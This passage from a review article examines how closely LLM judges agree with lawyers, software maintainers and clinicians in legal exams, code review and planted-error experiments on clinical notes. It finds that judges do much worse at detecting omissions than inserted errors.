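4. Count the wins over all 50 answers, and use a significance test to check that the judge's lead is larger than chance would explain.
5. Repeat with each of the other experts left out. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

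Suppose three experts score an answer 3, 6 and 7, and the automated judge scores it 5. Without the first expert, the average of the other two is 6.5, which is 1.5 points from the judge's score and 3.5 from the omitted expert's. Without the second, the average is 5, the same as the judge's score. Without the third, it is 4.5. The judge is closer to the average than the omitted expert in all three cases, even though no expert gave the answer a 5.

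In the real test, the judge won 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers against the three experts, or 71% overall, and all three leads were statistically significant. The researchers had also given the judge no head start. (The test allows one, on the grounds that a cheap judge may be worth using even if it is slightly worse than an expert.)

However, beating an expert in this test is easier than it sounds. Fan and colleagues also tested imaginary graders who give every answer the same mark. One who always gave 3 had an average win share of 50.7%, about as close to the other experts as a real expert was. No such grader passed, because passing requires a clear lead, and the automated judge's 71% is well above the constant grader's score. But that score still shows how much the experts' marks varied. A judge can win many rounds simply by being steadier than a single expert and about as strict as the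 average one.

Strictness seems to have mattered. On average, GPT-4o marked 1.19 points higher than the experts, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 0.3 to 0.4 points lower. Taking the lowest of several scores corrects for a generous judge, which may be why combining models helped here when it had done little or nothing for the medical judges in Rwanda. Fan and colleagues chose this combination because it was the cheapest that beat all three experts on these same 50 answers, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat all three experts when used alone, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of combination.

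A more serious limit is that the experts were told to score how closely each answer matched the model solution, which the automated judge also had. An answer with about half of the relevant content was to get 5 points, and one with about 70% was to get 7. In one exam question, two people living in Switzerland and one living in France have a contract, and one of the Swiss residents wants to start arbitration against the other. The student has to say whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act determines if their arbitration clause is valid. According to the model solution it doesn't, because Switzerland's highest court looks at where the parties to the proceedings live, and both live in Switzerland. A language model answered that the Act does apply, and cited the wrong article.

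The automated judge gave this answer 0.2 out of 1, citing the omission of the court's case law among other faults. A lawyer should notice such an omission, but the automated judge could find it by comparing the answer with the model solution, which included the case law.

### Greek bar exams: which part of the answer matters

A reference answer doesn't show which of its sentences are essential. Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *GREEKBARBENCH*, tested whether an automated judge improves when lawyers mark those sentences. They used questions from the exam that law graduates in Greece must pass to practise. Two licensed Greek lawyers graded five models' answers to each of 87 questions. They scored each answer separately on its use of the facts, the statutory articles it cited and its legal analysis, which produced 1,305 annotated samples from 435 answers.

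The lawyers agreed well with each other. Their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74. (Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it also suits numerical scores.)

In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the candidate has to say who is liable. The model answer is that the assistant is liable for her own negligence and the dermatologist is liable as her employer, each under a different article of the Civil Code. For every question, the lawyers highlighted the passages of the model answer that dealt with facts, articles and analysis, then marked the few words in each passage that were essential to an answer.

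Seven models served as judges, with and without these markings. They had the model answer both times. Chlapanis and colleagues measured agreement with "soft pairwise accuracy", which compares how the lawyers and the judge rank the models that wrote the answers. For each pair of models, a statistical test gives a p-value for the claim that the first is better, once from the lawyers' marks (p_lawyers) and once from the judge's (p_judge). The measure is the average of

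1 − |p_lawyers − p_judge|

over all pairs. If the lawyers' marks give 0.02 and the judge's give 0.30, that pair contributes 0.72. A judge therefore loses points for being unsure where the lawyers are sure, even if it has the two models in the right order.

With the markings, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 0.723 to 0.856, and GPT-4.1's from 0.807 to 0.855. The two lawyers scored 0.85 against each other on the same measure. So the model answer alone left out some of what the lawyers knew, and a few highlighted words supplied much of it. Some weaker judges did worse with the markings. Gemma-3-27B fell from 0.819 to 0.749, and GPT-4.1-nano from 0.542 to 0.372.

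These figures are weak evidence about individual answers, because the measure compares whole models, and there were only six across the three exam sessions. The lawyers who marked the passages also graded the answers, so part of the gain may come from the judge learning what these two lawyers cared about. A third lawyer might have highlighted other words.

### Korean court cases: recognising a legal issue

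The Swiss and Greek results come from overall marks. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) split the grading into much smaller questions. On these, the lawyers agreed with one another more than with any automated judge.

The researchers had a language model turn each of a set of Korean district court judgments into a tree of legal issues. The top level states what the plaintiff wants, such as an insurance payout after a death. The next level lists the points on which that depends, such as whether the death was an accident under the policy, and the level below that covers whether something external caused it. Each issue comes with the party's argument and the court's conclusion. Other language models then received the facts of the case and had to predict the court's decision and explain their reasoning.

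Seven licensed Korean lawyers, in two groups, checked the answers to 44 such cases, which contained 300 issues. For each issue, they recorded whether the answer addressed it and, if so, whether it reached the same conclusion as the court. If each group went through all 300 issues, they spent little more than a minute on each one.

The researchers combined these verdicts into a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. The two groups of lawyers agreed on this score with an alpha of 0.87, while judges from the GPT and Gemini families agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. Small open models did worse, down to 0.20 for Gemma-3-4B. Half of the score depends on the final decision, which is graded mostly by comparing two stated outcomes, so agreement on the individual issues may well be lower than these numbers.

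The automated judges mostly erred by being too lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Lee and colleagues examined in detail, often accepted that an answer had covered an issue or resolved it correctly when the lawyers said it hadn't, and rarely made the opposite mistake. According to the researchers, it treated similar legal concepts as identical. The lawyers were stricter even though they were instructed to be generous about coverage and to accept any legally equivalent argument. To judge equivalence, a grader has to know which differences in wording change the legal meaning. The lawyers' guide gives the example of "dismissal" and "rejection" of a claim, which mean similar things in everyday speech but are different rulings in a Korean court.

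The automated judge had a list of the issues that had to be present, but it lacked the legal knowledge to determine reliably whether an issue in the text matched one on the list.

The Korean study may also explain why the automated judge in the Swiss study looked better than the experts. A single mark out of ten lets each expert weigh the parts of an answer differently, which favors a consistent judge. Lawyers have less room to differ on a series of yes-or-no questions, so the judge's own mistakes are easier to see.

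Newer automated judges may not be as lenient. GPT-5.4, the 2026 judge in *Legal Research Bench*, also marked individual items from a list, and it was stricter than the attorneys on 7% of items and more lenient on 5.6%. Better models may explain the change, but the attorneys' rubric items may also have been easier to match than the issues from Korean judgments.

### Does the model answer explain the good results?

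If automated judges do well in law mainly because someone has told them what a good answer contains, they should agree with lawyers less without that guidance. The first thing to check is what guidance each automated judge received.

| Study | Work graded | What the judge had | Agreement with lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Swiss exam answers | Professor's model answer | Closer than the left-out expert on 68–74% of answers |
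| Chlapanis and colleagues | Greek bar exam answers | Model answer, with or without key passages marked | 0.86 or 0.72 for GPT-4.1-mini (soft pairwise accuracy) |
| Lee and colleagues | Predictions of Korean court decisions | List of issues with the court's conclusions | Alpha 0.62–0.74 for GPT and Gemini judges |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Answers to US legal research questions | Attorneys' rubric | Kappa 0.72 |

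All of these judges had help from an expert or a court, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because none of the comparisons ran the same judge on the same answers without that help. The closest test is the Thomson Reuters result described earlier, in which a judge with a gold answer tracked legal experts' ratings much better than one that gave an overall score. But the two judges also used different scoring methods, so either the method or the gold answer could have caused the difference.

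Lee and colleagues also gave their judges the full text of the court's judgment and asked for a single mark from 0 to 10. The judges agreed with one another less than when they worked through the separate issues, although the judgment contained everything in the list. Giving a judge the right answer is therefore not enough, and it also helps if someone has divided that answer into points to check.

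*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against this explanation. Language models wrote Chinese appeal court judgments, using the first court's judgment and any new facts from the appeal. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the results from 0 to 5 on verdict, facts, use of statutes and logic. Four legal experts evaluated 50 randomly chosen cases, and the paper reports strong correlations between their scores and DeepSeek's on all four criteria.

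The verdict scoring is not quite "reference-free", as they call it, because the automated judge compared the verdict with the real court's ruling. A judgment that wrongly upheld or overturned the first decision automatically got 0, so strong agreement on the verdict is unsurprising. If the label does hold for the other three scores, the automated judge had to assess the handling of facts, statutes and logic with its own knowledge of Chinese law, and it still put the judgments in roughly the experts' order. But a correlation can't show whether it was too lenient, and 50 cases is a small sample. The finding suggests that a recent automated judge can do part of this work without a reference answer, but only a direct comparison would show how much.

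### Memos, contracts and advice

There is much less evidence about the work lawyers do for clients. Chlapanis and colleagues note that most benchmarks with difficult legal questions and free-text answers are proprietary, so outside researchers can't use them to test a judge. One they describe, BigLaw Bench from the legal AI company Harvey, has detailed instructions, written in advance, on what earns and loses points for each question. The attorneys' questions in *Legal Research Bench* are closer to practice than an exam is, but the judge in that study also relied on a rubric. None of these studies shows an automated judge matching lawyers at grading a memo, a contract or a piece of advice when nobody has prepared a rubric.

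The exam results may not carry over to legal practice, because preparing an exam or a benchmark already settles many of the questions that a practising lawyer has to answer, such as which facts matter. Lee and colleagues extracted the facts of each case from the whole judgment, which the court wrote after hearing both sides and deciding what was relevant. A client's story has gaps and irrelevant details, and a reviewing lawyer may notice that the writer of a memo should have asked for a missing document.

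A related problem is how to grade points that the court's judgment or model answer does not include. In the Korean study, an answer earned points only for issues that appeared in the court's judgment, so an argument that both parties had overlooked earned nothing, however good it was. The Swiss experts were told not to penalise additional points that were legally sound, but the automated judge's prompt said to assume that the model answer was complete and to penalise additions unless the judge was certain that they were correct and relevant. These instructions discourage credit for raising a point nobody asked about, which is sometimes a lawyer's most valuable contribution.

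Training a model on such scores can make this worse. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its score on the issue lists, its conclusions became more accurate, but it covered fewer issues. They think it learned to avoid the subtler ones, where a mistake could spoil the rest of its reasoning.

The Korean researchers needed cases with one correct outcome, so they also sensibly left out those that depended on a court's discretion. They removed criminal cases and any judgment that mentioned compensation for damages, pain and suffering, or the division of fault between the parties. But advice about how much a court is likely to award draws heavily on experience, and one would expect lawyers to use tacit judgment there. The Swiss exams kept some of this uncertainty. In some model answers, the professor accepted either conclusion if the argument was sound, which leaves the grader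 to decide whether it is. Automated judges differed most from experts on answers that the experts themselves disagreed about.

Citations cause a different difficulty because courts often repeat a rule in many decisions, and a lawyer can properly cite any of several. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Korean Supreme Court decisions cited for the same rule about fraudulent transfers of property, while each judgment cited only one or two of them. An automated judge that compared citations with those in the judgment would have marked many correct ones as wrong, so the researchers didn't score citations. References to statutes are usually to one specific provision, so Fan and colleagues wrote the Swiss norm into the prompt and told the automated judge to expect the exact paragraph, number or letter.

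It is hard to tell from these results whether the automated judges know a particular country's law, because the model answer makes much of that knowledge unnecessary. The Swiss exams go back to 2016 and some of the law has changed since, so an expert and a judge who both follow an old model answer can agree on a mark that is now wrong. The four judges that Fan and colleagues compared by language correlated with the experts at 0.88 to 0.94 on English answers and 0.72 to 0.84 on German ones, but only 13 answers were in English, so the difference could be due to chance.

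Fan and colleagues also had automated judges grade answers written by people. The judges' marks agreed less closely with experts' marks on these answers than on answers written by language models. The researchers attribute this to the prompt, which was designed for the longer answers that models write, whereas law students learn to be brief under time pressure. A firm that wanted to compare its lawyers' memos with a model's would therefore have to check the judge on both kinds of text.

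The prompt for the Swiss exams instructed the models to speak "directly and authoritatively", without disclaimers and without suggesting that the reader get legal advice elsewhere. That suits an exam answer, but a lawyer advising a client often has to say that the law is unsettled, or that the advice depends on a fact still to be confirmed. An experienced colleague would mark down a memo that left this out. Since the prompt excluded most such warnings, the experts and the automated judge had almost no chance to disagree about them.

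## Software: maintainers deciding whether code should be merged

Programmers who want to change a shared software project usually submit a pull request, which contains the proposed change (a patch) and a short explanation. A maintainer reads it and either merges the patch into the project or asks for revisions. Most projects also run unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. These tests give software an automatic check that medicine and law lack, but maintainers still reject a lot of code that passes them.

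### What maintainers rejected after the tests had passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study of how often this happens. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in open-source projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes unit tests.

Four active maintainers of three of these projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written a patch, though it concedes that they could sometimes have guessed.

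The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned final details on which maintainers differ. METR used 68% as the baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

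After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about a third of all patches with the adjustment, or about 23% without it. Maintainers would therefore have rejected roughly four in ten of the passing patches with the adjustment and six in ten without it. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

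The adjustment assumes that noise only makes maintainers reject good patches. If they also accept some bad ones by mistake, the true gap is larger. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points, well above zero even at the low end.

METR sorted the maintainers' objections into three main groups. Some patches failed on core functionality, meaning they didn't solve the problem or had bugs. Others solved the problem but broke other code. The rest had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

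The mix of failures changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and did not actually work. With Claude Opus 4, many fewer patches failed the tests and many more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

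The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest may have stricter conventions, or its reviewer may have been stricter. The data can't separate these explanations because pytest and Sphinx each had only one maintainer reviewing.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt at each problem, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting might have removed many of the faults. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every submission. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may well be different for models of late 2026.

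The automated grader in this study was a set of unit tests, not an LLM judge, so METR measured what tests miss. Unlike ordinary tests, an LLM judge can flag code that is verbose or duplicates an existing function.

### Whether AI reviewers raise the same objections

AI tools already review a lot of code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI tool had written and an AI tool had reviewed, 8.8% of all the AI-written ones they could identify. In most of them the same product did both jobs, which is a concern given how strongly GPT-5.5 favoured its own medical answers. (People may have reviewed these pull requests as well.)

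METR didn't run an LLM judge on its patches. The closest test comes from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. Once a contribution builds without errors, its proofs are correct, but maintainers still have to decide whether it follows the library's conventions, states results at the right level of generality and is worth including.

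For *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 15,895 versions of Mathlib contributions, all of which built successfully. They labelled a version "merge-ready" if the maintainers had accepted it, and "not merge-ready" if the contributor later revised it or the project never merged it. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged 500 versions of each kind. In the setting with the most information, the agents could read the whole repository (the project's stored code) and received summaries of Mathlib's style guides, the results of automatic checks and the contributor's description.

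Codex recognised 92% of the merge-ready versions but only 12% of the others. Claude Code returned a usable verdict in just 56% of cases.

Some of the "not merge-ready" labels are probably too harsh, because contributors may revise a sound version for trivial reasons or abandon it for personal ones, but this doesn't explain the whole result. Codex rejected at most 8% of the versions that maintainers had accepted and 12% of those they hadn't. It approved nearly everything, so its verdicts barely predicted the maintainers' decisions. The test measured judgment of project norms, with correctness already settled, and Codex, an agent from early 2026, almost completely failed it even with the written norms in its prompt.

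Newer AI reviewers do better on correctness. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own check of the labels. The models could run the code and write tests for it.

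At the highest of three effort settings, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At the lowest setting they accepted 65 to 78%. The models rarely rejected correct patches, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all models and settings. Most rejections of wrong patches named the defect that the stricter tests check for, so they weren't lucky guesses.

A good reviewer of late 2026 therefore finds about half of the faults that these tests miss. Part of the shortfall may not be the reviewer's fault, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the reported problem may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The tests are based on the fix that the project adopted, so a reviewer with only the problem report would have had to guess what the maintainers wanted. Shen and colleagues also told the reviewers not to reject code for its style, so their results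 don't cover METR's code-quality objections.

Another approach, used in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), is to turn human reviewers' comments into tests that the code passes only after someone has fixed the issue. An AI tool reviewed the original code, a coding agent revised it according to the tool's comments, and the researchers ran the tests. Current tools identified about 40% of the issues. This method has the advantage of not depending on how a comment is worded, but it works only for objections that can become a test, and many complaints about naming or unnecessary complexity probably can't.

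AI reviewers do much worse on text that no test can check than on ordinary code. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents what commands to run in a project and what conventions to follow. They collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files, and gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full repository. Two people checked whether each AI review contained the same concerns. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 3.9% of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2% and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%. For ordinary code, Yang and colleagues cite 20 to 32% for single tools on the benchmark just described, and 73 to 77% for the best tool on a different one.

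Contributors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that the AI reviewers raised. Some of the missed concerns would have been easy to check. In 38 cases, a human objected that the file mentioned something that didn't exist in the project, such as a directory. None of the AI reviewers raised any of these objections, and in one case OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.

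Still, these percentages don't measure how much expert knowledge the AI reviewers lack. Nobody had a second group of maintainers review the same files, so it's unclear how many of the first group's concerns another person would have raised. The AI reviewers also missed almost every human concern about spelling and layout (OpenCode raised 2 of 76 and the others none), and noticing a spelling mistake takes no professional training. Much of the low score must have other causes, such as the shortness of some reviews (a third of Codex's were under 600 characters).

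### What each side chooses to comment on

Human and AI reviewers also comment on different things on real projects. In Yang and colleagues' sample of instruction files, human reviewers pointed out that something was missing in 24.6% of their comments, compared with 5.4% for AI reviewers. Formatting accounted for 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of AI comments.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports a similar difference for code. Security was the theme of 19.1% of human reviews but only 2.0% of the 2,000 AI reviews. AI reviews dealt with design more than four times as often as human ones, and almost a third of AI reviews concerned general best practices. These are shares, so a tool that constantly comments on style will have a low share for security even if it finds many security problems. Engineers acted on the AI reviewer's security and correctness comments about as often as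 on a colleague's, so its weakness may be in which issues it raises rather than in its ability.

The largest comparison, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of AI comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what the code was for, discussed how to test it and passed on knowledge about the project. Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. A maintainer may discover that a change shouldn't be merged by asking "why do we need this?", which a judge that only returns a score can't do.

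Some of the missing information lies outside the pull request. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported AI feedback that was wrong because it ignored relevant code or documentation elsewhere. Access to the repository should help, although it did little for the agents that reviewed Mathlib.

### Judges that know the answer

LLM judges do very well at matching a finding with a known fault. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) presents a tool that looks for security flaws and explains them. GPT-5.4 judged whether each explanation described the actual flaw, using the flaw's official description and the patch that fixed it. Two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 findings and agreed on all of them. The judge agreed with them on 48 (96%) and rejected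 the other two, which the students had accepted.

As with the gold answers in law, someone had already done the expert work of finding the flaw and deciding whether it was dangerous, so the judge didn't have to.

An automated judge that compares code with a known answer can be too strict. A merge conflict occurs when two programmers change the same lines and someone has to combine their work. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a judge compared proposed resolutions with the one the developers chose. On 292 cases with human labels, it never accepted a resolution that people considered undesirable, but it rejected about 35% of the acceptable ones. It gave too little credit to good solutions that differed from the developers'. This strictness is safe for a project that wants to keep bad code out, but a model trained on such verdicts would learn to imitate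 one solution when several are acceptable.

Results are more mixed when the judge has to rate how serious an error is. In *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote editorials, which explain how to solve a programming-contest problem. A former International Olympiad in Informatics medallist and Gemini 3 Pro, which could see the official editorial, both assessed the same 22. In 18 of the 22 cases, they agreed on whether the method was correct (kappa 0.61). Of the seven that the expert considered incorrect, they agreed on the severity of only three (kappa 0.15).

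Seven cases are far too few to establish that automated judges are bad at assessing severity, and Hadhoud and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. It is worth testing on a larger sample because almost any patch has faults, and maintainers have to decide which ones are serious enough to block a merge.

### What reviewers want to know about the author

Maintainers consider more than the code itself. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

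Respondents also wanted different evidence for AI-written code. More than half (55.2%) said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough to convince them, compared with 28.5% for human-written code, and they relied less on test coverage. Unclear ownership of AI-written code was a reason for 29.3% to pause the review, twice the share for human-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a companion paper based on a survey of the same size, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) explain that ownership matters because even a correct change can be hard to review if nobody can say why it is needed, answer questions about it or maintain it after it is merged.

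An LLM judge could check whether a pull request includes an owner's name or a note that AI wrote the code, but it can't tell from a patch whether the person who submitted it understands the code or will still be available when it breaks. A maintainer may know the contributor or can ask them.

These are reviewers' own accounts of what they do, and their behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision, and labelling it as written by a human or by AI had no clear effect. In METR's study, the maintainers weren't told the source and had no real contributor to question, so concerns about the author probably explain little of the 24-point gap.

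Merge decisions depend on more than the code, which complicates studies that use them as the standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a 2014 analysis by Tsay and colleagues of 659,501 pull requests, in which a contributor's earlier involvement with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. A judge trained to predict merges would partly learn who is well known. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of pull requests with only AI reviewers and 68% of those with only human reviewers, and a judge could learn the wrong lesson from this difference too. Poor AI reviews may have put contributors off, but maintainers may also have left the bots to review pull requests that they never meant to merge.

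The reasons for a rejection can be hard to recover afterwards. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) used two language models to label why projects had rejected pull requests. Even when the two models agreed, they labelled most of the maintainers' rejections "unclear", and the researchers had to correct the results using a sample that one researcher had labelled by hand.

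### Which objections a judge could read from the repository

Maintainers' objections fall roughly into three groups: the code is wrong, it doesn't follow the project's conventions, or it will cause trouble later. METR's categories of core functionality and broken code belong to the first group. Its code-quality category covers the second and probably some of the third, since METR had no separate category for future problems.

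An automated judge can find most of the evidence about correctness in the repository. It can see which other parts of the program use the changed code, and it can run tests. But it may miss a rule that the developers never wrote into the program. One flaw in Liu and Böhme's sample let users share a file that they had no permission to download. Their tool missed it because nothing in the code or in general security practice links permission to share a file with permission to download it. A maintainer would know that the two belong together in that application.

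Some conventions are written down in style guides and style-checker settings, while others appear only in the existing code. If a project always uses its own function for reading dates, a judge with access to the repository could work out that new code should use it too. When a contributor to LangChain wrote style rules for an AI assistant, a maintainer objected that the project's style checker already enforced them, which anyone could have confirmed from the project's files. So conventions are the group where judges can improve most without help from experts. The Mathlib result suggests that early-2026 agents made poor use of this material, and nobody has yet repeated the test with the models of late 2026.

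Human reviewers also miss breaches of convention. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that AI agents often write new code where they could have reused existing code, yet reviewers reacted more neutrally or positively to AI-written pull requests than to human-written ones. An automated judge trained on these reviewers' labels would learn to overlook the duplication too.

Foresight depends least on what is in the repository. A maintainer of Quarkus, a Java framework, responded to a proposed instruction by asking whether the project wanted AI tools to use a certain feature at all. At BuildBuddy, a maintainer wanted general guidance in one shared document instead of several new files for particular code editors. Old discussions and the change history contain some clues about such preferences, but they don't record plans the maintainers haven't announced. Of 98 human objections that a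 rule or file shouldn't exist, OpenCode and Claude Code each raised five and Codex raised one. Those three reviewers had the repository but not the project's discussions or plans, so a judge that also had the discussions and plans might do better.

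## Experiments that remove a fact and ask who notices

In a planted-error experiment, researchers take a sound text, change one thing in it, and see whether a rater gives the changed version a worse verdict. Because they put the fault there themselves, they can tell when the expert and the automated judge both miss it, which they couldn't do by only comparing the two verdicts. If they add false statements to some copies and delete facts from others, they can measure separately how well raters catch errors of commission and omission.

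In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues ran such an experiment on clinical notes, reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In three published audits of these notes, omissions made up 54 to 86% of errors. The standard automated check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems, so a judge that can't detect omissions would miss the most common kind of error.

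### Making sure a fact is really gone

The researchers first needed to know what each note should contain. Clinicians had written notes for two public collections of acted or simulated consultations, but anyone who used those notes as the answer key would count some correct objections as false alarms. When a language model checked 98 of the notes against their transcripts, it found at least one clinically important discrepancy in every note, with an average of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. This doesn't mean that the clinicians were careless, because the check was strict and the notes in one collection are short by design.

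Fox and colleagues built the key from the transcripts instead. A language model without access to the notes listed the facts in each consultation, with a supporting quotation for each. Three more model calls checked the list for unsupported, trivial or missing items. The researchers tested the method on consultations whose facts human authors had already listed, and it recovered 646 of 650. They then had a model repair each clinician's note until it agreed with the list, producing a "clean twin" of the note.

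Each flawed note differs from its clean version by one added, altered or removed fact. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. The researchers tried 126 times, and a panel of two models accepted 71 of the results. It rejected the rest mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also built notes in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remains elsewhere.

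The final test set has 202 notes with a commission, 293 with an omission and 112 clean twins. Of the omissions, 150 are complete, 86 leave a fragment and 57 leave a restatement.

### Near chance on omissions

The researchers tried eight versions of an automated judge, all using the same GPT model. Every prompt asked whether the transcript supported everything in the note. The researchers varied whether the prompt also asked if anything important was missing, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they used one answer or combined eight.

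Their main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge scores the flawed note lower than its clean version, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The measure works like AUC, except that each flawed note is compared only with its own clean version.

The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Some of the low scores are unsurprising because half of the judges had no instruction to look for missing facts, but the four that did still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. One of these four rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and the same in 63%, which gives 0.585 when ties count as half.

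In real use there is no twin, and the judge has to flag or pass each note on its own. The two yes-or-no judges that looked for missing facts flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

In one case, the transcript establishes a critical examination finding, and the clean note records it twice, in the examination section and in the doctor's impression. The researchers deleted both statements from one copy and only the examination statement from a second, so the impression in the second copy still cites a finding that the examination section no longer records. The single-prompt judge passed all three versions. A method that checks facts one at a time identified the missing finding in the first copy, and a physician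 who didn't know whether the note had been edited agreed that it was missing. No method in the study flagged the second copy.

Fox and colleagues cite similar results from other studies. In *Judging is not enumerating*, Wenhui Chen and colleagues (2026) planted faults in lists of acceptable answers, and models reviewing the lists caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) found that a clinical judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. Hussain and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for replies from mental-health chatbots, but their score depends on how common each fault is.

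### Why an omission is hard to see

Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text to check. To find a commission, a judge can take a sentence from the note and look for support in the transcript. To find an omission, it would have to go through the whole transcript, decide what belongs in the note, and look for each item there.

The idea comes from more general experiments in *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes. Language models received the original and the shortened version and had to list the missing lines. The task requires no expertise, and a simple program could do it perfectly.

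The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. A perfect score is 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average of 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6, both with reasoning switched on. GPT-4o scored 42.0. Finding inserted lines was much easier. When the researchers added lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored nearly 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code.

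Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss deletions because attention, the mechanism that relates one piece of text to another, can only pick out text that is present. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on code rose from 35.7 to 64.9.

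This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where each gap is, so the model only has to look up the same place in the original. That would make the task easier for a person too. The experiment shows that finding the gaps is a large part of the difficulty, whatever the cause inside the model. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

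### Stricter judges, but no sharper

If the judge has nothing to check, rewording the question shouldn't help much. Fox and colleagues tried several common remedies. They tracked false alarms as well as detections, because a judge can catch more faults simply by reporting faults more often.

Researchers tested an automated judge on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled wrong statements. When they added an instruction about completeness to the judge's prompt, it flagged 97% of the faulty texts instead of 88%, but also 73% of the sound texts instead of 53%. The AUC was almost the same for both prompts (0.80 and 0.81), so the judge had become stricter without getting better at telling faulty texts from sound ones.

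Asking about completeness, using scores instead of yes or no, and combining eight answers each raised paired discrimination for omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average. Together, the three remedies raised it from 0.50 to 0.63, but detection on single notes remained useless.

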